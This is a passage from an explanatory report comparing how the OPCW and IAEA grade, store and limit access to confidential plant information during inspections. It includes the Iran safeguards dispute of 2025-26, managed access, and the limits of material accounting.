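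Nothing in Part V stops a government from marking everything HIGHLY PROTECTED. States "should" take the criteria into account, but the Director-General cannot lower a grade that a State has set. If most governments marked everything that high, staff would spend a lot of time on permissions, and the mark would no longer show them which papers needed the most care. A State that marks everything RESTRICTED to save itself trouble would give some papers too little protection, and its own firms would be the first to suffer.

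The drafters could leave States this much freedom because grading a fact does not let a State withhold it. If an inspector wants to report that two kilograms of thiodiglycol are missing, the State can choose the grade of that fact. But it cannot object to including the fact in the preliminary findings if the team, after full consultation, maintains that it is relevant to the inspection.

### Six items from the ink plant

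Suppose that the inspection of the ink plant has produced six items, and an official has to grade them without special instructions from the State. All paragraph numbers refer to Part V.

| Item | Grade | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Annual tonnage of thiodiglycol, from the declaration | Whichever grade the State chose | 2.2(a), 3.2(a) or 4.2(a) |
| Site plan | HIGHLY PROTECTED | 4.2(d)(ii) |
| Process flow diagram | HIGHLY PROTECTED | 4.2(d)(i) |
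| List of customers and the quantities they bought | HIGHLY PROTECTED | 4.2(d)(v) |
| Sample from a reactor, with its analysis | HIGHLY PROTECTED | 4.2(b) |
| Recipe for an unrelated ink, seen on a whiteboard | None, because nobody may record it; inspectors protect it as HIGHLY PROTECTED | 4.4 |

Almost everything an inspector handles on site falls into the top grade. In most inspections the plan, the diagram and the customer list can stay at the plant, so the OPCW never formally grades them. Its inspectors must still protect them as HIGHLY PROTECTED while using them (paragraph 4.3).

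The site plan is harder to grade than it appears in the table. Facility agreements and their attachments are among the examples for PROTECTED (paragraph 3.2(f)), so a plan attached to the ink plant's agreement fits two grades. The State can choose between them. If it does not, the safe course is to use the higher grade, because the marking rules give a document the grade of the most sensitive thing in it. Staff may mark individual paragraphs at lower grades, or move the sensitive material into an annex, so that one drawing does not slow access to the rest.

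If the team cannot analyse the sample on site, the OPCW sends it to a designated laboratory, an outside laboratory approved for the purpose. The laboratory must sign a secrecy agreement and may receive only the confidential information it needs for the job. The OPCW must also notify the State that the laboratory has access.

The results then go into the inspection report, which makes the report harder to grade. Inspection reports are an example for PROTECTED, but sample results are an example for HIGHLY PROTECTED, and a report normally inherits the grade of its most sensitive source. The easiest solution is to put less into the report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance anyway. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW must also, if necessary, rework the contents into a less sensitive form before the report goes beyond the Secretariat and the inspected State. For example,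 the report can state the fact relevant to compliance, that the sample contained no Schedule 1 chemical, without revealing anything about the additive that makes the ink dry quickly.

The whiteboard recipe is the strangest of the six because there is no document to mark. In practice, the rules for the highest grade apply. The inspector may not write the recipe down or describe it, even to a colleague on her own team. If her photograph of a reactor includes the whiteboard, the team must return the picture to the State or destroy it under the State's supervision. If nobody notices until the picture has reached The Hague, it becomes HIGHLY PROTECTED unless the State specifies otherwise.

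### How long a grade lasts

A State may say how long a grade should last. If it does not, the grade lasts indefinitely.

This default suits the firm, because the official in The Hague has no good way of telling which secrets are still valuable. A reject rate from 1998 is probably worthless, since the plant has changed its equipment, but an ink recipe can stay valuable for decades. The default also fills the archive with papers that no longer need protection, so the policy encourages States and the Director-General to review old grades. When the OPCW disposes of records, the Director-General may ask the States that supplied them for written consent to remove the grade.

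Nobody at the OPCW can change the grade of a State's information without that State's written consent. The rule still applies when OPCW staff include the information in their own documents, so an official cannot lower the grade of the ink plant's tonnage by copying it into a memo. If staff wrote a document whose grade depended on what it revealed about a particular State, the Director-General needs that State's written consent to declassify it.

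States that supplied or received an item may ask for a new grade, and so may staff at branch-head level or above who use it. They are supposed to have a clear operational need. The OPCW must carry out a request from the State that supplied the item, though the Director-General may first discuss the consequences with that State.

Documents written in The Hague can also change grade when their contents change. A draft report that mentions a discrepancy at the ink plant may be more sensitive than the final version, which explains that a flow meter was faulty.

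Requiring the State's consent makes outdated grades slow to correct. If the ink plant closed twenty years ago and its owner went bankrupt, disclosure may no longer hurt anyone, but the grade remains until the State agrees in writing to change it. Governments have little reason to give such requests much attention. Still, if OPCW officials could decide for themselves when a firm's secrets no longer needed protection, governments would have a reason to supply less information, and the OPCW depends on that information.

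Removing a grade does not make the item public. The OPCW can publish information about a State only after a separate decision, and only if the State has requested or agreed to its release.

### Who may read a graded item

In the OPCW's system, an item's grade determines how it is handled but not who may see it. Access is based on need to know, so a person may see an item only if a defined task requires it.

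Seniority does not entitle staff, or members of any OPCW body, to confidential information. An analyst who checks Schedule 2 declarations may read the ink plant's tonnage even if the State has marked it HIGHLY PROTECTED, because she needs it to do her job. A department head whose work does not involve declarations may not read it even if it is only RESTRICTED. When it is unclear whether somebody needs an item, the Director-General makes the final decision.

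Higher grades carry more formalities. For PROTECTED and HIGHLY PROTECTED items, whoever grants access must refer explicitly to the reader's professional functions, and for HIGHLY PROTECTED items the permission must be in writing, case by case. To copy a HIGHLY PROTECTED paper, a member of staff normally needs the registered consent of a senior colleague, and the office must keep track of who has the paper at any time. These rules probably reduce the number of readers a little, because people will not apply for permission to read something they can manage without, but the grade cannot keep out someone who needs the information.

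The Secretariat must also tell a State at least thirty days before a member of staff gains access to confidential information about its territory. Staff store papers about particular sites under codes, as far as verification allows, so that someone who finds a misplaced page cannot immediately tell which plant it describes.

Member governments can also see the data, which may be the most uncomfortable part of the system for a firm. The Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to routinely give every member State the data it needs to be assured that the others are complying. The policy calls this "an unquestionable need to know". Annual declarations are the clearest example. The rule applies at every grade, so even if the ink plant's government marks the plant's tonnage HIGHLY PROTECTED, the figure still goes to any member government that asks for it, including those of countries where the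 plant's rivals are based.

A receiving government has to protect the figure at least as well as it protects its own information of comparable sensitivity, and must explain how it does so on request. It may pass the figure only to officials and authorised people concerned with the Convention who need it for their work. This is a real duty, but the firm has to trust many administrations whose habits it doesn't know, and a higher grade only makes them store the figure more securely. A firm worried about foreign governments therefore gains more from declaring a less precise figure than from a high grade. For Schedule 3 chemicals, a plant's output is declared only as a band, so no receiving government learns the exact amount.

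Information outside this routine exchange is shared less freely. If another State wants details of the ink plant to help clear up a doubt about compliance, the Director-General, or one senior official acting for him, has to confirm that the requesting State needs them, and the State that the information concerns has to agree. A RESTRICTED note about the plant could therefore reach fewer governments than a HIGHLY PROTECTED declaration.

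In 2008, an accredited representative submitted a confidential paper by making an appointment and handing it to two members of staff in a particular room at OPCW headquarters, and the OPCW acknowledged it with a signed note. The OPCW asked States not to use e-mail, ordinary post, couriers or insecure fax machines, because it could not guarantee that nobody had read the paper on the way. When a document was ready for collection, staff told the delegation by fax, and if the title was itself confidential, the fax mentioned only "a document". The 2017 policy also provides for secure electronic transmission, so much of this traffic may since have become electronic.

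### The IAEA's own markings

The manager of the fuel factory might likewise want to know the names of the IAEA's grades, the harm each one represents, and whether his government can choose among them. But the IAEA does not seem to publish the levels it uses to mark safeguards information or the criteria that separate them.

A few IAEA publications carry confidentiality marks or discuss classification, but they do not show how the IAEA would mark the manager's scrap figures. The *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only", but these marks only restrict the circulation of that report, which is from the Director General to the Board of Governors. *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015) covers how to identify and classify sensitive information, but it advises States on information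 in their own care. The IAEA's 2025 draft revision, also meant for States, has a chapter on assessing the impact of a disclosure and classifying information accordingly, which is similar to the OPCW's criteria.

The public documents set out a general duty of secrecy. The older safeguards system, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026), covers particular supplied plants and materials rather than a State's whole nuclear programme. It requires the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Staff may disclose such secrets only to the Director General and to colleagues he has authorised because their official safeguards duties require it. INFCIRC/153, the model for the fuel factory's agreement, contains a similar duty. The preamble to the UK's 2018 Additional Protocol with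 the IAEA (UK government, 2018) repeats the obligation and adds technological secrets.

This amounts to a need-to-know rule, much like the OPCW's. Access depends on an official's task, so someone with no safeguards duties has no right to see the scrap figures, whatever their rank.

The two organisations differ more in what they tell other governments. Under the older nuclear text, the IAEA may not tell any State, organisation or person what it learns through safeguards, with a few exceptions. It may give specific information to the Board, and to staff who need it, but only to the extent necessary for safeguards. The Board can decide to publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards, and can release more if all the States directly concerned agree. The text has no provision like the OPCW's routine exchange of declarations. Because the Board's members represent governments, some foreign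 officials would learn of a serious problem at the fuel factory, but they should not see the accounts from an uneventful year.

That restriction may matter more than a published set of grades to a firm that mainly fears a rival's government. But the factory's manager cannot find out from the public texts what protection an unmarked figure receives, how long any marking lasts, or whether the IAEA needs his government's consent to change it. The IAEA's internal rules may cover all three points at least as strictly as the OPCW's do. The IAEA treats protecting information as a responsibility it shares with the State, so the manager's best source is probably the national office that deals with the inspectors.

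## Information that stays on the site

The manager of the fuel factory cannot find out how the IAEA would mark his drawings, but that would matter less if the drawings never went to Vienna. Both inspection systems let certain papers stay at the plant, where inspectors read them. This is an exception in the nuclear system, because a State normally has to send the IAEA a description of every nuclear plant it has.

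### What the questionnaire asks

The description goes on a form called the design information questionnaire, and the IAEA has templates for different kinds of facility. The questionnaire covers the subjects listed in paragraph 43 of INFCIRC/153, so the fuel factory's form would show the layout of the building and the flow of uranium through it. For the accounts, it would describe where the operator draws the boundaries of the material balance areas, how staff measure the uranium that crosses them, and how they carry out the physical stocktake. The State also has to tell the IAEA who is responsible for the accounts and which health and safety procedures visiting inspectors must follow.

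The State sends the form, although the firm knows most of the answers. The State reports less about a place that uses only a small amount of nuclear material, such as a university laboratory. That report covers where the place is, who runs it, what it uses the material for and how it accounts for the material.

### When the State must send it

The deadlines are in Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical document in which a State and the IAEA agree on how to apply the safeguards agreement. The original Code 3.1 asked for a new plant's design information normally no later than 180 days before the plant received nuclear material. The IAEA's Board accepted a much earlier schedule in February 1992, and the version that followed is known as modified Code 3.1:

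| Situation | What the State sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| The plant exists when the safeguards agreement takes effect | Completed questionnaire | Within 60 days |
| The State decides to build a plant, or authorises construction | Preliminary design information | As soon as it takes the earlier of these decisions |
| Builders are about to start | Questionnaire based on preliminary construction plans | At least 180 days before construction |
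| The plant is about to receive nuclear material | Questionnaire based on the plant as built | At least 180 days before the first delivery |
| Someone plans a significant change to a plant | Details of the proposed change | As soon as the decision to modify the plant is made |

Suppose a government authorises a second fuel factory in March 2030, builders start work in January 2032, and the first uranium arrives in July 2036. Under the original rule, the IAEA might not receive the design until January 2036, almost six years after the decision, when the pipes would already be in place. Under modified Code 3.1, it would hear about the factory in March 2030 and have a full questionnaire by July 2031.

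The first notice can be very short. The IAEA gives the example of a State that reports "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each" and provides the location, drawings and process layouts later. Early notice can save money because designers can allow for cameras and measuring points before construction starts. But it can also be the most commercially sensitive notice a firm gives. A competitor who learned in 2030 that the firm planned to double its capacity would have six years to sign up the firm's customers.

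### Checking the paper and then the building

IAEA staff check a design twice. In a design information examination, they study the questionnaire to see whether it is complete and makes sense. They also work out where uranium could leave the process without passing a measuring point, which helps them decide where inspectors should measure and where cameras should go. Both are among the uses that paragraph 46 permits. An examination is mostly reading, so staff can do it wherever they have the papers.

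In a design information verification, inspectors take the description to the plant and compare it with what is there. At the fuel factory, an inspector might follow the pipes from the cylinder store to the powder line, looking for a valve or a doorway that is missing from the drawings. She might also count the furnaces. If the questionnaire lists three and she finds four, the factory may be able to make more pellets than the State declared, and the IAEA's monitoring plan no longer matches the factory's equipment.

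Visits can begin during construction, when an inspector can still see a trench or a duct that a floor will later cover. The IAEA has the right to examine and verify the design from before construction until the plant's final decommissioning. A State with an Additional Protocol must also provide a map of the site and describe each building on it, whoever owns the building. Otherwise a workshop next to the plant might not appear in any drawings.

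The IAEA re-examines the design because plants change. A new press, for example, might block a camera's view of the scrap store, and the IAEA would need time to move the camera before the press arrived. The State therefore has to report a significant change when the decision is made, and again after the work is complete. The Facility Attachment lists the changes that need advance notice, while smaller ones can wait for the next routine report on the plant's inventory. The IAEA can also re-examine the design because of better instruments or experience at other plants.

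A firm therefore has to keep the questionnaire up to date and tell its government about a planned renovation before work starts.

### Designs that never reach Vienna

Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 makes an exception for design information that a State regards as particularly sensitive. The State can ask the IAEA to examine it on the State's own premises. The State does not have to send it to Vienna, provided that it remains on those premises, readily available for the IAEA to examine again.

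The paragraph lets the State judge what is sensitive, without having to show that a leak would cause serious damage or to choose a grade. As with the OPCW's grades, the State can have this freedom because it can't use it to withhold anything. IAEA staff still see the drawing, and the State's decision changes only where they see it.

Suppose the fuel factory has a furnace of its own design, and a drawing of it shows a gas flow that gives unusually uniform pellets. The manager first has to persuade his government to ask for the special treatment. The government then sends the rest of the questionnaire in the usual way and tells the IAEA that it can examine the furnace drawing at the factory. Two IAEA officials travel there, read the drawing, and note the furnace's capacity and that it has one entrance and one exit. They put the drawing in a cabinet and close it with an IAEA seal. Paragraph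 8 does not mention seals, but a seal lets the officials confirm on their next visit that nobody has replaced the drawing, and lets the manager confirm that no inspector has read it without an escort.

The United States has a domestic version of this arrangement. Under its rule on sensitive commercial information, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can withhold such information and choose a place where IAEA inspectors may read it.

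Paragraph 8 works best if a State uses it for a small part of the design. The IAEA cannot plan an inspection from Vienna if it does not know the factory's address, capacity or general layout. The paragraph's wording arguably allows a State to call all of this particularly sensitive, but the IAEA would then have to send staff to the country whenever it wanted to plan anything.

### Papers at the chemical plant

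In its policy, the OPCW expects that in most chemical plant inspections, process flow diagrams, site plans, process settings, on-site sample analyses and detailed customer lists may stay at the plant, and that inspectors will use them only during the inspection (Part V, paragraph 4.3).

The two systems probably differ because inspectors use the documents for different purposes. The IAEA needs a plant's design between visits to plan measurements and equipment that may stay in place for years. An OPCW inspector at the ink plant mostly needs the flow diagram to find her way around and decide where to take a sample, and the OPCW has little use for it afterward.

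The Secretariat never classifies these papers because they do not go to The Hague. The OPCW holds the ink plant's tonnage of thiodiglycol, which many people in the trade could guess, under one of the three grades, but it does not hold the temperatures and reaction times, which are worth far more and have no formal grade. Inspectors still treat the papers as HIGHLY PROTECTED while using them, and the facility agreement should specify a grade where possible. After the inspectors leave, the papers are safe mainly because they stay in the firm's own building.

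In one respect, keeping information on the site protects the firm better than any grade could. The OPCW has to share some data with member governments whatever the grade, but it cannot send them a diagram locked in a cabinet at the ink plant. The manager also doesn't have to wait for his government's written consent to remove an outdated grade.

By keeping information on site, the firm also gives up the OPCW's record of who has seen it. The policy requires the Secretariat to record each time a staff member has access to a document or file that holds confidential information, and to keep the record, but this system doesn't cover documents that inspectors read at the plant. If a rival later obtains the ink plant's process settings, the OPCW's registers in The Hague will not show which inspectors saw them. A careful firm would keep its own list of who read which drawing and for how long, and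 ask the lead inspector to sign it.

### What inspectors take home in their heads

Inspectors can remember a drawing even if it stays on the site, and how much this matters depends on the kind of secret. An inspector who studies the ink plant's flow diagram for an hour will probably forget nearly all of the pipe diameters, flow rates and valve settings. A competitor would need hundreds of these numbers to copy the plant, so keeping the diagram on the site protects them well. But the inspector may well remember that the firm adds the thiodiglycol after the second reactor, when everyone else in the trade adds it before the first. If that is the firm's real discovery, keeping the diagram on the site may not protect it.

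Keeping information on the site helps protect long secrets, such as a full set of engineering drawings, because they are hard to carry away without a copy. An inspector can remember a short secret, such as a single temperature or the name of an additive, so it needs protection before the inspector reads it.

Paper can also leave a site by mistake. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report to its Board in September of that year, inspectors at Fordow, an enrichment plant in Iran, kept some pages of the plant's questionnaire at the end of an inspection on 14 May and took them to Vienna, when they should have returned them to the IAEA's working place at the plant. The IAEA gave the pages back on 26 May and expressed regret the next day. It maintained that the pages, which described some of the interior, contained nothing that compromised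 the plant's security and that the incident did not breach confidentiality. Iran called it a breach of the safeguards agreement and withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors.

According to the IAEA, this was a small error that it corrected within two weeks. But Iran had only the IAEA's word about what happened to the pages during those twelve days. Papers stay on the site so that the owner does not have to rely on anyone's word about how they are treated elsewhere, and two people removed that protection by packing their bags carelessly.

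### Questions that come up after the visit

Headquarters also loses quick access to papers that stay at the plant. An analyst in Vienna might notice a new ventilation stack on a satellite image of the fuel factory and want to know whether it stands above the special furnace. She can find out in a few minutes if the drawing is in her files, but if it is in a sealed cabinet at the factory, someone has to travel there to check.

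The nuclear rule requires the State to keep the drawing readily available, which limits the delay. The OPCW's policy has no such condition. It makes the ink plant's papers available only for use on site during an inspection, and a Schedule 2 site receives at most two routine inspections a year. If an analyst in The Hague has a question a week after the team returns, she can ask the State to clarify, but she may wait many months to see the diagram.

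Second opinions also become expensive. Only the people who travelled have read the drawing, so if one of them mistook a bypass pipe for a drain, no colleague is likely to notice. Nor can an analyst lay the drawings of ten fuel factories side by side to find the one with an odd feature. (Firms may count this as an advantage, because a person who can compare ten factories for signs of diversion can also see which one is the most efficient.)

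Inspectors can reduce the problem by taking away conclusions instead of documents. The officials who examined the furnace drawing can report to Vienna that the furnace has one entrance, one exit and a stated capacity, which is most of what the IAEA needs and would help a rival very little. But they have to decide during the visit which facts will matter later, and they would not have noted, for example, the position of a ventilation stack that did not yet exist.

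### Iran since June 2025

If visits stop, the IAEA can still read the copies in Vienna but not the papers at the plant. Iran is the clearest recent example of what an inspectorate can and cannot know when it loses access.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The Board also found that the IAEA could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material, a finding that INFCIRC/153 allows without proof that any was diverted. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

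After 13 June, the IAEA received no updated design questionnaires or accounting reports. In a letter of 15 August, its Director General asked Iran for updated questionnaires and for special reports on the enriched uranium at the damaged plants. A questionnaire from before the attacks would have been of limited use at a bombed plant, since it could not show which halls had collapsed or which doors still opened. The ordinary rules on design changes are written for changes that someone plans and reports in advance, but nobody in Iran had planned these. The IAEA needed a new description of the plants before it could plan a safe or thorough visit.

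Access improved for a while after Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on procedures for inspections. By 12 November, according to the next report in the series, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors had returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant and to four undamaged facilities in Tehran. They had not visited any damaged facilities. The IAEA still wanted a special report on those, along with accounting reports and updated questionnaires for all the undamaged facilities. On 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

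The hardest case is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025 and agreed to a request for immediate access. The visit was due the following day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but the IAEA cancelled it when the attacks began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had come under military attack, but the IAEA has not been able to confirm this.

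Modified Code 3.1 is meant to prevent this situation by requiring a State to send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a plant. If Iran had followed it, the IAEA would probably have known the location long before June 2025. Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 but stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA says that Iran cannot drop it unilaterally, and that Iran is the only State with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply it.

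In February 2026, the IAEA offered Iran a compromise close to the arrangement in paragraph 8. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, it told Iran in a letter that IAEA staff could examine the design at the plant or elsewhere, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Iran would not have had to send a drawing abroad or let anyone into the plant for this first step, although the IAEA hoped to verify the building immediately afterwards. Ten days after the letter, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA again stopped its inspections.

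Inspectors returned to Bushehr at the start of June 2026 and examined updated questionnaires for its three units, which are among the 22 facilities that Iran has declared. That month, the Board asked Iran for full information on its nuclear material and the design of its facilities without delay. In September, the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

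On-site storage did not cause any of this. Iran has refused access to plants whose designs the IAEA already holds, the IAEA pulled out its own inspectors because of the bombing, and Iran says that it cannot carry out normal safeguards under the threat of further attacks. But information that had already left the sites has proved valuable. The IAEA can still estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, because it had Iran's declarations, its own earlier measurements and the plants' past operating records. It has no comparable figure for the new plant at Isfahan. If a State kept most of its design information at its plants, the IAEA would be unable to make such estimates for any of them once visits stopped. Paragraph 8 requires the State to keep the papers available, but a government that has already closed its plants to inspectors is unlikely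 to show them the papers.

The IAEA reported again on 13 November 2026, seventeen months after the attacks began. It normally aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month. Tabnak's Persian version of the report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes visits to Bushehr in September and October, where inspectors checked the stock of nuclear material and examined design information. The IAEA had given notice of visits to several other facilities, but Iran had allowed none of them. The IAEA urged Iran to consider gradual technical steps that would let inspectors return. It still did not have the plans or location of the Isfahan enrichment plant.

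## Limiting what inspectors and instruments can see

Even if a firm keeps its flow diagram in a cabinet, inspectors walking through the plant can learn secrets from the machines they pass, the dials they read and the samples they take. Both inspection systems therefore let the State limit what inspectors see and measure, as long as the inspectors can still find out whether the site complies.

### Managed access at a chemical plant

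Under managed access, the inspectors and the State negotiate how much of a place the team sees and what it does there. The most detailed rules are in Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, which covers challenge inspections. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a State that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of any facility, declared or undeclared. The firm that runs the facility may therefore have no facility agreement and no experience of inspectors.

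Part X, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists seven measures a State may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. A State can also propose others.

| Measure | What the inspector still learns | What a cheat could try |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | What the remaining records show | Removing incriminating papers along with the price lists |
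| Covering displays, stores and equipment | The size and position of whatever is under the cover, and often the pipes that lead to it | Covering a reactor that makes a banned agent |
| Covering computers and electronic systems | That the system exists and roughly what it controls | Covering the controls of an undeclared process |
| Logging off computers and turning off data displays | Whether the plant is running | Turning off the display that shows an odd temperature |
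| Limiting sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present | Whether the sample contains any of them | Making a poison that is on no schedule |
| Letting inspectors choose a set number or share of the buildings, or of the spaces inside a building | What is in the ones they choose | Hiding everything in one room and hoping they choose others |
| In exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of the site | What those individuals see | Misleading a person who has no colleague to consult |

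A State that uses these measures must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. Part X suggests lifting part of a cover, or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Suppose the ink plant covers a pigment mill of its own design. The manager could raise the cover far enough to show that no pipe connects the mill to the thiodiglycol line, and the inspectors could wipe the floor around the mill for traces of mustard gas. They would learn the mill's size, but not how it grinds pigment.

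The sixth measure, random selective access, is better at finding a stockpile than a few flasks. Suppose a site has 20 storerooms and the inspectors may open five at random. If a cheat has filled four rooms with drums of a banned agent, the inspectors have a 72% chance of opening at least one of them. If he has put everything in a single room, the chance is 25%. In either case the firm keeps 15 rooms private, and neither side knows beforehand which ones. Even a 25% chance of exposure may deter a government that has a lot to lose.

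Timing matters as much as covers do. The State learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they reach the country's point of entry. If it disputes the accusing State's boundary for the site, it has up to 36 hours after their arrival to bring them there, and the two sides can then argue about the boundary for up to 72 hours. It must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival. A cheating State that drags out every stage therefore has about five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry.

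He cannot use those five days freely. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the State must start recording the vehicles that leave. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they can log and photograph the traffic, check departing vehicles under managed access, and take air, soil and effluent samples in a 50-metre band outside it. But they may not search people who leave, or their private cars. A chemist could therefore drive home with a notebook and a small flask, but removing a reactor or cleaning every drain on the site would be much harder.

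The ink plant would have less time because it is a declared Schedule 2 site. The State must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing and planning before entry may take no more than three hours. In the area the facility agreement covers, inspectors have "unimpeded" access within the agreement's limits, and managed access applies to the rest.

A firm may worry most about the observer whom the accusing State can send. The observer stays in contact with that State's embassy throughout and hears about the team's findings as they come in. Nationals of either State cannot be inspectors, but this ban does not cover the observer, who could come from the country where the ink plant's main rival is based. Managed access protects the firm because the observer sees only what the inspected State allows.

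### A rule without a test

No State is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect. Because the procedures are untested in a real dispute, the best evidence for them still comes from rehearsals such as the British trials at military sites.

It is unclear why no government has requested a challenge inspection. Governments may not have had suspicions strong enough to justify one, or they may have preferred to raise them privately. A request is also a serious accusation, and under Article IX of the Convention, the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours if it finds the request frivolous or abusive.

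Managed access probably adds to governments' reluctance to request challenge inspections. An inspection may last only 84 hours unless the inspected State agrees to extend it. A government that requested one would risk the team finding nothing because the evidence had left in a private car or was in a room that was not chosen. The accused State could then present the international report as proof of innocence. The limits that made challenge inspections acceptable to governments may also have made them less willing to request one.

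### Managed access for nuclear inspectors

The nuclear rule on managed access is Article 7 of the model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540. It applies to complementary access, for which the IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when its inspectors are already at the site for other work. A State may ask for managed access to prevent the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. It can tell the IAEA in advance where managed access may apply.

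Article 7 doesn't list specific measures, such as covering equipment or switching off screens, so the IAEA and the state work out the measures for each place. These measures must not prevent the IAEA from doing what it needs to do to give "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" there. This standard is demanding because it is harder to show that something is absent from a building than to check a declared quantity.

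Suppose the fuel factory has a research building where engineers are developing a new coating for fuel tubes, and the IAEA asks to visit it. The firm covers the coating machine and marks a path through the building. The inspector walks the path with a radiation detector and wipes a cloth over benches, door handles and the floor near the machine. She learns how large the laboratory is, how many people seem to work there and what other equipment it has, all of which a rival would like to know, but she does not learn how the coating works.

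The cloth suits this purpose because it picks up particles too small to see. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that tiny particles invariably escape when people process nuclear material, and that a laboratory can tell from them whether someone has enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The IAEA also gives each sample a code number so that the laboratory does not know where it came from. It is difficult to clean a building well enough in 24 hours to defeat the method.

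But a cheat could exploit the limits of a wiped cloth, which picks up evidence only of nuclear material. An engineer who spins an empty centrifuge to test its bearings leaves no uranium on the bench. The Additional Protocol covers this kind of fuel-cycle research, and an inspector checking for it would have to see the machine, or enough of it to know that it is not a centrifuge. The firm may then have to uncover the machine, which exposes its secrets more than wiping a cloth would.

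### Measuring only what goes in and out

Inspectors can sometimes leave a secret machine covered and count the declared nuclear material that passes through it. Paragraph 46(b)(iv) of INFCIRC/153 provides the legal basis by allowing a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), a guide for plant designers and builders, still mentions the option.

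At the fuel factory, the line might go around the furnace that produces unusually uniform pellets. Staff measure the uranium in the trays entering and leaving the furnace, and at the stocktake they measure what remains inside. The inspectors check these figures and calculate the material unaccounted for in the usual way. They do not need to know the temperature, the gas flow or the baking time.

Inspectors still learn the furnace's throughput and how much material it loses. If the accounting area covered the whole factory, the furnace's losses would be mixed with those of the presses and the powder line. A separate area has a disadvantage for the firm because it gives the furnace its own yield figure. That figure shows how well the recipe works, and might interest a rival more than anything visible from the doorway.

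A cheat could try to hide a theft in the measurement error. Suppose 400 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% pass through the furnace in a year, and the error in the balance has a standard deviation of 0.2% of the throughput. That is 800 kilograms of uranium, containing 32 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA raises an alarm at three standard deviations, here 96 kilograms of uranium-235, because a lower threshold would cause too many false alarms. It treats 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium as an amount that could be enough for a weapon after further enrichment. If someone removed that much, the alarm would sound only about one time in four.

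The problem grows with the size of the plant, as Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) showed for uranium enrichment in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*. They assumed the same 0.2% error, the smallest the IAEA expects at any plant that handles loose material, and calculated the uncertainty in a year's accounts for plants of five sizes. The last two columns here follow from their figures and the alarm limit.

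| Plant capacity (tonnes of separative work a year) | Standard deviation (kg of uranium-235) | Loss with an even chance of detection (kg) | The same loss in units of 75 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13 | 39 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 78 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 76 | 228 | 3.0 |
| 6,000 | 152 | 456 | 6.1 |
| 9,000 | 220 | 660 | 8.8 |

The large commercial plants operating or under construction when Boyer and colleagues wrote had capacities of several thousand tonnes of separative work, a measure of how much enriching a plant can do. At that scale, accounting alone could miss a loss big enough for several weapons. Inspectors also need seals and cameras, so that a cheat cannot rely on small accounting errors and has to get the uranium past this equipment too.

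Seals and cameras work reasonably well for a furnace, because a cheat can only steal material from it. The owner of an enrichment plant could also make an undeclared product by feeding in uranium that appears in no record. The declared inputs and outputs would still balance, and inspectors who stayed outside the line would see nothing wrong.

### Inside the cascade hall

When an inspector first asked to enter the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo, the plant refused. Demetrius Perricos, a former IAEA official, recalled this in *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the American national laboratory PNNL. He said inspectors were free to stay outside, but from there they could not give any assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

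The governments involved set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980 to settle the matter. According to Menzel (1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*), the project brought together six holders of centrifuge technology and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency. Perricos named the six as the three URENCO countries, Japan, Australia and the United States. After two and a half years, the participants agreed on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, where the linked centrifuges stand.

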